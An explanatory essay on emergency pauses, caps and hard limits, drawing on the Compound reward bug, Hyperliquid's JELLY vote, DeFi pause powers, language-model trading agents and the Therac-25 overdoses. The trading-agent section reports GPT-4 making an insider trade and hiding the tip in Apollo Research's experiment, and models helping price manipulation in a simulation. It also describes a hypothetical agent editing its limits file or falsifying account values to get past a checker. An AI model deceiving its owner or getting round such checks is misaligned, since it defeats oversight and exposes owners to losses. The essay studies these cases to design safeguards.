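A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain under shared rules. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold and pay out money, and it follows its code even if someone objects. Its developers can change it only if they built in a way to do so.

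Compound's smart contracts let people lend and borrow digital tokens. By October 2021 users had deposited $18.5 billion, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Lenders and borrowers earned rewards in COMP, a token then worth about $300. Each COMP carries one vote on changes to the contracts.

According to Compound's documentation, anyone with 25,000 votes can submit a proposal in the form of executable code. Token holders review it for two days, then vote for three. If a majority and at least 400,000 votes support it, the proposal goes into a timelock, a contract that holds it for two more days before it can take effect, so any change takes at least a week.

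The designers had good reasons for the delay. CoinDesk (2020) reported that the timelock gave users who disliked a change time to close their positions. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, it was also meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. Compound added the review period later through *Governance Analysis Period* (2021), a proposal to give developers more time to check new code for errors. Together with a slightly longer vote, the review period increased the minimum time for a change from 4.6 days to seven.

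All these reasons concern changes that might hurt users. But the delay applied to every change, including repairs.

### The Compound error

The faulty update, Proposal 62, let token holders set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers and fixed some older bugs. Its developer, Tyler Loewen, wrote in *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* that the code had run on a test network for nearly a month without trouble. Staff at Compound Labs, the company that first built the service, had helped review it. Token holders approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to zero, and it took effect on September 29.

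Compound's contract keeps a running total, for each market, of the reward earned per deposited token. It also records where that total stood when each user last collected. A user's new reward is:

reward = (market's total now − total on the user's record) × user's balance

Suppose the total starts at 100 and has risen to 103 since a user with 50 tokens last collected. The user earns 3 × 50 = 150 units. In six markets, however, some users' records held a zero instead of the starting value. The contract replaced such zeros only if the market's total was above its starting value. The update had just set the total in those markets to exactly the starting value, so the zeros remained. With a total of 100 and a zero in their record, a user with 50 tokens would get (100 − 0) × 50 = 5,000 units instead of none.

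BlockSec's *The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) traces the faulty condition to Loewen's repair of an older bug and notes that changing this one condition was enough to correct the error. One user collected 4,466 COMP, worth about $1.3 million, in a single transaction.

Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to disable the payments, as ITPro's *Buggy DeFi update mistakenly issues $90m worth of COMP coins to users* reported. The project did have a pause guardian, a small group of community members who could switch off four of the contract's functions at once, but reward payments were not among them. Compound's team removed the claim option from its website, but *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) points out that users could still claim rewards directly from the contract.

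The faulty contract held only about 280,000 COMP, which at first seemed to limit the damage. But a second contract, the Reservoir, supplied it with more, and anyone could trigger a transfer. Nobody had done so for about two months, and more than 200,000 COMP had built up there. Rekt's *Compound*, an anonymous article on a site that covers such losses, describes the team waiting and hoping that nobody would notice. Three and a half days after the error began, somebody triggered the transfer, which sent another $68.8 million to the faulty contract.

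By mid-October, Compound Digest could account for the exposed tokens roughly as follows. The dollar values assume a price of $300.

| Outcome | COMP | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users claimed and returned | 163,000 | $49 million |
| Users claimed and had not returned | About 200,000 | $60 million |
| Nobody claimed | 130,000 | $39 million |

Leshner had offered people 10% of the tokens they returned and threatened to report the rest to the US tax authorities as income. Within about two hours he called this approach "bone-headed", according to Fortune (2021). Users still returned about 45% of what they had claimed, although the code did not require it. No depositor lost money. The loss fell on holders of COMP, whose share of the total shrank.

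Within hours of the discovery, a developer submitted an emergency proposal to suspend all rewards. It won the vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but the developer cancelled it on October 6. Suspending rewards would have caused transactions to fail in other companies' programs that automatically collected COMP during their users' transactions. Tally, which makes voting software for such projects, reported that some opponents cared more about uninterrupted service than about the tokens still at risk. A proper fix passed without opposition and took effect on October 8.

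So an operator who could pause the protocol might also have hesitated to do it. But a pause at any time in the first three days would have kept users from claiming the Reservoir's tokens. Rekt cites an estimate that they claimed $22 million of them.

A power to rewrite the contracts instantly would have been far more dangerous, because a thief who obtained it could have taken the deposits. The $60 million that users kept was about 0.3% of the $18.5 billion on deposit. If this power had prevented one loss of that size, it would have been worthwhile only if it added less than a 0.3% chance of losing all the deposits. A power to pause reward payments would have prevented much of the loss without putting the deposits at risk.

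The delay caused trouble again in August 2022, when a failed upgrade of Compound's price feed disabled its market for ether, one of the largest cryptocurrencies. Restoring the old feed required the same week-long process, according to Boardroom's *Compound Introduces an Improvement Proposal Process*.

### Hyperliquid's two-minute vote

Hyperliquid offers perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. It runs on its own blockchain, where operators called validators confirm transactions and can vote to remove a contract from trading. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) describes it as the largest decentralised exchange of its kind, with average trading of $6.6 billion a day in July 2026.

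When a trader's losses use up their collateral, the exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position. If the market cannot absorb the position, a communal pool called HLP takes it over. HLP also trades automatically on its own account.

On March 26, 2025, a trader exploited this arrangement by taking a large short position in JELLY, a thinly traded joke token, and then buying the token on other markets. The purchases pushed up the price until Hyperliquid liquidated the short position and the pool took it over. The pool was now short 392 million tokens, according to FXStreet (2025), so every one-cent rise in the price cost it $3.9 million while making the trader's own tokens more valuable.

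CoinDesk's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025) reported that the pool's paper loss peaked at $13.5 million. Other traders were buying JELLY to push the pool towards liquidation, and two larger exchanges, Binance and OKX, listed JELLY futures during the crisis. Some users feared that the pool would lose everything.

The validators voted to delist the contract and settle every open position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the short. In *A $12M Dessert*, Tikta quotes one validator operator who said the vote reached a quorum within two minutes. The pool made a profit of about $700,000 that day.

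Hyperliquid later gave JELLY's closing price as $0.037555. The choice of the lower price was therefore worth this much to the pool:

($0.037555 − $0.0095) × 392 million ≈ $11.0 million

That money came from traders who had bet that the price would rise. Blockworks' *A perp too far* reported that five validators run by the Hyper Foundation, which supports the exchange, held more than half of the voting stake. Critics called the arrangement a "validator put", after the put option, which limits its owner's losses. The pool's investors keep the profits in normal times, and the validators step in when losses get too large. Firms that compete with the pool on Hyperliquid have no such protection.

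The validators had a case for acting, because the market price was the result of manipulation and paying out at that price would have rewarded it. CoinDesk reported that the trader ended up with a small loss. The foundation promised to refund traders who had bet on a rise as if their positions had settled at $0.037555, except for addresses it had flagged as suspicious. The refund largely made up for the harm to ordinary traders, but it suggests that $0.0095 was hard to defend as a fair price.

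Stopping the market and choosing the price were separate decisions. A halt would have limited the pool's loss without favouring either side, but the price determined who paid. Hyperliquid could have published a formula for the price in advance, such as the average over the previous day. A manipulator can still raise an average, but it costs more because the price must stay high for longer. The pool would still have lost some money, which is normal for a fund that takes over failed positions.

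On Sui, another blockchain, voters with an interest in the result were more careful. After thieves took $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, Sui's validators froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the thieves' accounts, then put the recovery of the money to a vote. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that the Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral and that 90.9% of the stake voted in favour. It probably helped that theft is easier to judge than a short squeeze. But if Hyperliquid's foundation had abstained, the other validators would have had to decide whether to rescue the pool.

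### Stopping quickly and changing slowly

Compound's pause guardian is a compromise between these extremes. It can block new deposits, new loans, transfers and liquidations, but only a vote can switch them back on, so the delay applies to lifting a pause but not to imposing one. The guardian cannot stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing deposits. A thief who took over its keys could disrupt the service but not take anyone's money.

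The same principle could apply to numerical limits. If a contract caps loans in one token at $100 million, a guardian could cut the cap to $50 million at once, while an increase to $200 million would have to wait a week. A plan for Compound published by Goverland would instead let a council of five change market settings after a three-day period for token holders to object and a one-day timelock. The wait would be the same for raising or lowering a limit, so the council would need at least four days to tighten one in an emergency.

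Blocking liquidations protects borrowers when a price feed is wrong, but if the prices are right, it leaves lenders with loans whose collateral is losing value. This is a good reason to let a guardian pause individual functions instead of the whole service.

A pause can also last too long. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes one that ends automatically and cannot start again for some time, so that nobody can freeze users' money indefinitely. Such a pause still has to last longer than the repair takes. At Compound in 2021, a three-day pause would have ended several days before the corrected code took effect.

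A delay is also useful only if someone has the power to intervene during it. In July 2024 an investor known as Humpy tried to transfer 499,000 COMP out of Compound's treasury by winning a vote. Some of the voting power came from 118,089 COMP that Humpy had borrowed through Compound itself, according to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). Other token holders could see the danger, but nobody had the authority to veto a proposal once it had passed. The dispute ended with an agreement that Compound would create a scheme to share profits with token holders.

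The project then let any four of a group of eight trusted community members veto an approved proposal. Compound's *Add Proposal Guardian to Governor Bravo* (2024) set this power to expire after six months unless token holders renewed it. The security firm OpenZeppelin warned that the group could veto its own replacement, and recommended a maximum term in the code. The developers agreed but put off the change because the upgrade was urgent. A veto can also block a repair as easily as an attack. If such a group had existed in 2021 and vetoed the corrected code, the mistaken payments would have continued.

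A timelock is also weak protection when votes are cheap. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that an attacker on the nearly abandoned blockchain Neutron bought enough voting tokens for $20,200 to take control of applications holding $9.5 million. Pauses on Neutron and the connected Cosmos Hub kept the theft to $1.8 million, but validators had to stop the whole Cosmos Hub for about 24 hours, even for people who had nothing to do with Neutron.

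### A test of pause powers in 2025

In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, an exchange made of smart contracts that hold tokens in pools. Each affected pool had a fixed period during which Balancer's team could pause it, after which nobody could. Elem and Talmon report that this period had expired for one generation of pools, and the attacker drained them. The period was still running for the next generation, and the team paused those pools after a security firm detected the attack. Elem and Talmon cite Balancer's own figures of $94.8 million stolen and $45.7 million recovered or protected.

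The two groups of pools also differed in age and in some of their code, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, one attack hit pools with and without a working pause at about the same time, which is unusually direct evidence that the pause helped.

Balancer had added the expiry dates so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone with special powers. Unlike the expiry date on a temporary limit increase, these dates removed a protection, whether or not the code was safe. Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power expire only after the code has passed specific security checks.

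They also compared 52 well-documented interventions, most of them responses to attacks:

| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A few people holding keys | 38 | About 30 minutes |
| A council with a defined mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes |
| A vote or other community process | 5 | Days to weeks |

Councils contained more of the damage on average than the faster keyholders did, but there were only nine council cases, so the difference could easily reflect which attacks each group faced. Interventions aimed at single accounts or functions did no worse than those that stopped a whole service, which supports giving operators narrow powers.

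These response times look much shorter than earlier ones. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on financial smart contracts, found that 87 of 183 victims had a pause function. Of these, 51 used it within 48 hours, but only one within the first hour. Responses have probably become faster, but Elem and Talmon measure from when someone notices the attack, and their sample includes only attacks where somebody intervened.

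A quick response can also fail to prevent losses. During the Balancer attack, the operators of the blockchain Sonic froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but another account could still move the money with signed permission, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. Like Compound's guardian, Sonic's operators were ready to act but lacked the power they needed.

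### Caps written into the code

A cap on payments works without anyone having to notice the problem first. The Reservoir released 0.5 COMP per block, or about 3,285 COMP a day. Suppose Compound's contract had refused to pay out more than 10,000 COMP a day, about three times that amount. Over the nine days of the error, the most it could have paid is:

9 days × 10,000 COMP = 90,000 COMP

At $300 each, that comes to $27 million. Users claimed about 363,000 COMP, worth $109 million. The cap's only harm to honest users would have been an occasional delay, when many of them claimed saved-up rewards on the same day. A lower limit on each payment would have helped even more, since the 4,466 COMP that one user received at once was more than a full day's supply for everyone.

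Lim reports in *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* that, after the JELLY episode, Hyperliquid limited the part of its pool that takes over failed positions to a small share of the pool's total value. It also tied the maximum total size of positions in a token to the token's market value, which makes it harder to build a huge position in a token as small as JELLY. Validators would hold future delisting votes publicly on the blockchain.

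If the part of the pool that takes over failed positions loses too much, the exchange now applies automatic deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market to stop the pool's losses from growing. Under this rule, validators don't have to choose a price during a crisis, but some traders still bear the cost of others' failed positions.

The mechanism faced a severe test on October 10, 2025, when Hyperliquid partly or fully closed a large number of accounts within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). No vote could have handled so many accounts in that time. But an automatic closure can leave a trader with only half of a hedge, much as the London Metal Exchange's cancellations could. If the exchange publishes the rule, a trading agent can prepare for this, for example by constantly checking whether its hedge is still open. Developers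 can also write spending caps into a wallet that a language model operates, so that the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

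## Language-model trading agents: limits outside the model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can trade once someone connects it to a brokerage account or a crypto wallet. Its owner gives it instructions in plain English, called a prompt. Many owners also put limits in the prompt, such as never holding more than 10% in one stock or stopping after a $300 loss. The model usually follows these limits, but nothing blocks an order that breaks them. A limit that exists only in a prompt is therefore weaker than Citigroup's pop-up window, which at least appeared every time.

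### Who lets them trade

Individual investors have gone furthest in using trading agents. Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, opened its platform in May 2026 to agents that customers connect themselves. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced an agent built into its own app and reported that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the agents make nearly 30 million transactions a day, but Robinhood's figure counts uses of its tools, including price and balance lookups. That is about 200 uses per account each day, and the number of trades must be far lower.

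Ang (2026) reports in *Who's trading your crypto?* that crypto exchanges such as OKX, Binance and Bybit have added similar features. Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto data company Nansen, told Ang that the turning point would probably come in 2027.

Hobbyists are building agents too, though few people seem to use them. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found 215 public software projects for language-model agents that trade options. Developers had created 198 of them in 2026, and 129 within two weeks of one programming competition. 161 of the projects had no stars, the hosting site's equivalent of "likes".

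Banks and funds have used other kinds of machine learning for years, but they are more cautious with language models. In an April 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, she said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

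Human traders expect the slow adoption of trading agents to continue. In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that they saw rogue agents and the value of personal relationships as obstacles. Traders have an interest in believing this, but the slow adoption so far is consistent with their view.

### Why a rule in a prompt is not a hard limit

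A language model generates text one piece at a time. At each step it scores the possible next pieces, and a selection routine picks one, usually with some randomness. A rule in the prompt influences the scores, but so do the news, the account's history and the owner's latest request. The rule therefore makes a forbidden order less likely but not impossible.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured the effect of the random step on two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model saw a factual record and answered a yes-or-no question about it. In most cases the selection routine ruled out the false answer. Where it remained possible, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher.

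Models also make mistakes in arithmetic. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded shares and cryptocurrencies at live prices for 30 days in April and May 2026. Each account started with $10,000 in pretend money, and the models made decisions every four hours. In one version of the test, the prompt contained "hard" rules, including a cap on how much of the account could be in a single asset. Nothing enforced these rules, but a program later checked whether each decision had complied.

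| Model | Decisions that passed the hard rules | Return over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 4.4% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max had particular trouble with the single-asset cap. They often accepted the rule but then miscalculated, for example by wrongly combining their existing holdings with the new order. An owner could not have spotted this from the results, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned almost the same return.

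Newer models have since replaced most of these, and they probably calculate better. But an agent that decides every four hours makes 180 decisions in 30 days. If it follows a rule 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach in that period is:

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16%

A few lines of ordinary code can do the same sum correctly every time, at almost no cost.

### Trading under pressure

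Rules in a prompt may also conflict with the agent's goal. "Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure" (2023) describes the best-known experiment on this, by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Its manager told it that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and it searched for promising ordinary trades without success. A colleague then tipped it off about a merger that was not yet public. The model was told that management disapproved of insider trading.

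In the standard version, GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three quarters of the runs. In about nine in ten of those runs, it hid the tip from the manager when reporting the trade, and it usually kept to its false explanation when questioned directly. So about two thirds of all runs ended with both an insider trade and a false explanation.

Shkolnikov argues that the experiment does not show GPT-4 had deceptive aims of its own, because the prompt supplied the role, the goal and the pressure. The probability of the trade also changed substantially with how strongly the instructions discouraged it. This is a fair objection to some interpretations of the experiment, but it matters less for setting limits, because the order reaches the market whether the goal came from the model or the prompt.

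Shkolnikov also rebuilt the scenario with Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 to see when they would favour concealing the tip. Concealment was more likely when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. These gaps were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The figures measure how the models reported a trade, not how often they would make one, so they can't show whether newer models are more honest than GPT-4 overall.

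Pressure can also change how much an agent trades. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, had the small model Gemma 3 12B play a bank's silver trader in a simulation based on transcripts from a price-fixing lawsuit. In some runs, management reported a $4 million loss and warned that another would close the desk. In others, it reported a profit and promised to expand. These messages increased the agent's trading volume 10- to 19-fold but did not make it more willing to help another bank manipulate the price.

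A position limit outside the model could contain a jump in trading, whatever caused it. It would do little about insider trading or price-fixing, because an agent can do either with orders of normal size. A firm can ban trading in a company's shares when it knows it has inside information about that company, but in Scheurer's scenario only the model and the colleague knew about the tip.

### A separate program checks the order

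Alternatively, the model can propose orders and a separate program can check them. Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into an account for an agent and sets two limits. The agent may hold at most 10% of the account in any one stock, and it must stop buying for the day once the account has lost $300. A conventional program applies both limits, and only that program has the password for sending orders to the broker.

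The account starts the day with $2,000 in cash and $800 in each of ten stocks. One of these holdings is 20 shares at $40 each. The checker sets the cap each morning based on the account's value, and today's cap is $1,000 per stock.

| What happens | What the checker calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes buying 4 more of the $40 shares | 24 × $40 = $960 | Accepted, because the total is below $1,000 |
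| The model proposes buying another 10 | 34 × $40 = $1,360 | Rejected, because the total is above $1,000 |
| All ten stocks fall by 3.8% | $8,160 × 3.8% ≈ $310 | Halted, because the loss is above $300 |

The rejected order was for $400, or 4% of the account. It breached the cap only when added to the shares the account already held, a step that the models in the LiveMACE test often got wrong.

At the halt, the checker cancels open buy orders and refuses new ones, but it still lets the model sell shares the account owns. Like any daily loss limit, this one leaves the account holding its shares, so a further 5% fall in their value would cost it about $390 more.

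*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that bets on future events. A program outside the prompt checks each order against limits on its size and the agent's total exposure, and blocks new positions once the account has fallen too far from its peak. The program also records why it rejects an order, which helps the owner tell a bad order from a badly set limit.

The owner still has to turn a policy into exact settings. Some prototypes use a language model for this, but the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that doing so adds unpredictability to a part of the system that should be predictable. For example, the model might interpret "no more than 10% in one company" as 10% of the cash, or count two types of shares in the same company separately. The owner can catch such errors by reading the settings before they take effect and trying a few test orders.

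### When the agent can edit the settings file

The checker might read its limits from a file on the owner's computer that the agent can edit. This is realistic because Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex among the agents customers can connect, and editing files is a large part of what those tools do.

After the checker rejects the second order, the model looks for the cause and finds a line that sets the cap at 10%. It changes the figure to 20%, which raises the cap to $2,000, and sends the order again. This time the checker accepts it. The checker has worked correctly throughout, and its log shows an ordinary accepted order.

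An agent can bypass a limit without bad intent. Coding agents are often asked to find out why something failed and fix it, and a rejected order can look like another fault. A Goldman Sachs employee made a similar mistake in 2013 by lifting circuit breakers that were working properly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use instead of stopping.

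Protecting that one line would not be enough. If the agent can change the account's recorded value for that morning from $10,000 to $9,690, the calculated loss falls from $310 to zero and trading resumes. JPMorgan's new risk model similarly ended a breach without changing the limit or the positions. An agent that finds the broker's password can skip the checker.

The checker should therefore run on a separate computer, or at least under a user account that the agent cannot control. It should keep the password there, get prices and positions directly from the broker, and reject purchases when either is missing. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, Mannix (2026) calls for risk managers to take a more adversarial approach to agents, and these precautions would put that approach into practice. They take little effort and also protect against ordinary software faults.

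Even then, the limits bind only the agent. The owner can still raise the cap to 20% during an afternoon of losses, and a private investor has no risk manager to object. As with a smart contract's caps, delaying increases until the next morning would at least give the owner a night to reconsider.

### What brokers enforce

A broker can enforce limits that neither the agent nor anything on the customer's computer can change. At Robinhood, an agent can see all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in one dedicated account. If the agent only buys shares with money already in that account, a customer with $100,000 who moves $10,000 into it can lose at most $10,000 from the agent's trades, unless they add more.

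By default, Robinhood's built-in agent also asks the customer to approve each trade, but the customer can switch this off at any time. Many probably will, because Robinhood plans to let agents run strategies overnight, when an order that needs approval would have to wait until the customer wakes up.

Some checks leave the decision with the agent. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Unless something forces the agent to act on the warnings, they are a soft limit that the agent can override by itself. Wang and Saxena describe a similar weakness at the broker tastytrade, which requires a trial run before each order. The same agent does the trial run and confirms the order, so the check shows only that the two requests match.

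Alpaca, another broker, has no confirmation step in its official connection for agents, but it rejects the most dangerous type of options order from everyone. This protects customers better than a confirmation that the agent gives itself. The type in question is an uncovered option, in which the seller does not own what they may have to deliver. Suppose an agent sells someone the right to buy 100 shares at $100 each and receives $2 a share, or $200, for it. If the price rises to $250, the loss is:

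($250 − $100 − $2) × 100 = $14,800

This is more than the whole $10,000 account. A checker that counted only the option's $200 price would have calculated the risk as 2% of the account and accepted the order. For options, the checker needs to calculate the largest possible loss before the order goes out, and reject any order whose potential loss has no upper bound.

Enforced limits outside the model are far from standard. Wang and Saxena examined 26 options-trading systems, including the interfaces of eight brokers. Of the 22 that could place orders, ten enforced some pre-trade limit outside the model, but only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss beforehand. Seventeen of the 26 could trade without a mandatory human step. These numbers come from published code and documentation, and the researchers chose nine of the systems for variety, so the proportions may not hold for the whole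 market.

Brokers may feel little pressure to add limits outside the model. *What happens to your money* (2026), a review by the comparison site Finder, found that the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all make customers bear the risk of an agent's investment decisions. Robinhood also warns that agents may be hard to stop in real time. The market access rule gives brokers a reason to block orders that could leave them with unpaid losses, but a customer who loses only their own deposit costs the broker nothing.

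### A $250,000 tip

Finder also describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent that an OpenAI employee built in February 2026, gave $50,000 and told to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, it tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent everything it had, which was about $250,000 by the agent's own account.

The agent had no cap on each transfer, which the wallet or, as with Compound, a smart contract could have enforced regardless of what the agent intended. An agent that gives small tips could easily work with a cap of $100, and this transfer was about 2,500 times that. A position cap would not have caught the mistake, because the agent was sending money away rather than buying anything. A daily loss stop would have reacted only after the money was gone.

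A cap on each transfer can still fail if the agent makes many transfers. An agent stuck in a loop could send $100 a thousand times and lose $100,000, so the wallet also needs a daily limit, perhaps $500. The owner would then have to approve larger payments, which should be rare for an agent that tips strangers.

Payment cards already work this way. In May, Robinhood (2026) announced a virtual credit card for agents with a spending limit "that only you control". Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes the limit as monthly, and customers can also choose to approve each purchase. If Lobstar Wilde had used a card like this with a $500 limit, it could have lost at most $500 that month.

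### Approving every order

Another option is for a person to approve everything an agent does. In the June speech, Breeden called this "unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that agents may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability.

The arithmetic supports Breeden, at least for large firms. If a bank ran 1,000 agents that each proposed 40 orders a day, and a person needed 30 seconds to check each order, the checks would take about 333 hours a day. That is full-time work for more than 40 people, who would probably also develop alert fatigue because nearly all the orders would be fine.

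A private investor whose agent proposes only two trades a week can reasonably be asked to approve each one. A busier agent could trade freely within its limits and ask for approval only to exceed them. In the earlier example, the owner would have seen one request, for the order that took the holding to $1,360, and could have refused it or approved that order alone.

### Agents that act alike

Limits on individual accounts do not control what many agents do together. Suppose 150,000 agents, about the number of agent accounts at Robinhood, each hold $1,000 of the same stock and all decide to sell after reading the same bad news. Each order is within its account's 10% cap, but the orders total $150 million. Citigroup's limit on each stock similarly did not cap the total across stocks.

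*The Agentic ETF* (2026) argues that agents that use similar models and signals may crowd into the same trades and make prices more volatile. Robinhood's built-in agent makes this more plausible because it offers only a few models, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, customers give their agents different instructions, and two copies of the same model may trade very differently if one is told to buy cheap shares and the other to follow trends.

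There is little direct evidence. Margolin's simulation comes closest, because its silver-trading agent was told that agents of the same model ran the other banks' desks. When one of those banks asked for help moving the price and praised the agent's importance to the plan, the agent went along with 18% of the requests. This rose to 40% when a second bank joined in. But the second bank made no statistically significant difference when the first used other kinds of persuasion, and each version had only ten runs. Another limitation is that the experiment tested whether an agent gives in to others, whereas agents could crowd into a trade without communicating.

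The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding. Breeden mentioned the project in June but gave no results.

Breeden said such simulations could also test whether an agent's objectives should include public goals, such as keeping markets stable. If designers only added such a goal to the prompt, it would have the same weakness as any other prompt rule. An agent selling $1,000 of shares would also have no data showing that 149,999 others were about to do the same.

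The Bank is also considering a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. This could halt a sell-off that no single firm can see, but it would be harder to design than a switch for one agent. The usual compromise of blocking only trades that add risk would not work, because each agent in a sell-off is reducing its own risk. Stopping all the agents would also remove any that were willing to buy, and could leave some with a hedge only half in place.

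A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a way to recognise their orders. Brokers that give agents dedicated accounts could mark orders from those accounts, but without a mark an exchange might not be able to identify them. Halting trading for everyone avoids this problem but also stops people who have nothing to do with the fault. When trading restarts, thousands of agents that read the same news during the halt could all send orders in the first second unless brokers let them back in gradually.

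## Safety interlocks in radiotherapy, nuclear power and driving

An interlock is a device or program that prevents a dangerous action unless a safety condition is met. A microwave oven has one that keeps it from running with the door open, and a hard limit on a trading agent works in much the same way. Builders of medical machines, reactors and self-driving cars have also had to decide which protections people may switch off. Investigators have reconstructed some accidents involving these machines almost second by second.

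### A radiotherapy machine that relied on its software

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiotherapy machines, only 11 of which had been installed, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it hit a target with an electron beam about 100 times as strong, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, because nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

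An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this, and its computer mainly added convenience. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), moved more of the safety checks into software and left out some of the earlier hardware safeguards. AECL's safety analysis excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy, but did not justify the figure.

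The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared some software, including a serious error. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week when new students started using it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, discovered only after the Therac-25 accidents that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the error. The Therac-20's hardware had kept the beam off each time, so nobody had a pressing reason to look for the cause.

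A broker's limits can hide a fault in a trading agent in the same way. Suppose an agent occasionally sends orders ten times too large, and the broker rejects every one. The firm loses nothing and may never investigate. If it later connects the agent to a broker with looser limits, the same fault could cost it a lot of money. Firms should therefore find out why a hard limit took effect, even when it prevented any loss.

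### The overdose at Tyler

On March 21, 1986, a patient at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive an ordinary dose of 180 rads of electrons. The machine's operator, outside the treatment room, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and quickly pressed the return key repeatedly to accept the other settings, which were correct. The screen showed a message that the beam was ready.

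When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, the program began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout that time, but because of an error it checked only at the start, so it missed the correction she finished within the eight seconds. Another part of the program detected the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. This left the machine set to fire a beam meant for X-rays through the equipment for electrons.

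When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The patient had felt something like an electric shock the first time and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

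Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription. The patient died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The centre also had an independent firm check for electrical problems, then put the machine back into use. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The operator and the centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then reproduced the fault by typing quickly, which the engineers had not known to do. A trading firm that restarts an agent because its engineers cannot find a fault takes a similar risk.

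### P for proceed

The Therac-25 had two ways of stopping after a fault. A "suspend" required a complete reset. After a "pause", the operator could resume treatment by pressing P, up to five times before the machine suspended treatment. Many error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number, and the operator's manual did not explain them. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

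These conditions encourage alert fatigue, which Citigroup's traders also suffered from, but the Tyler operator had another reason to press P. She testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. People will override a soft limit more readily if they believe there is a hard one behind it. A trader may likewise dismiss a warning, assuming that the broker or exchange would block a really dangerous order.

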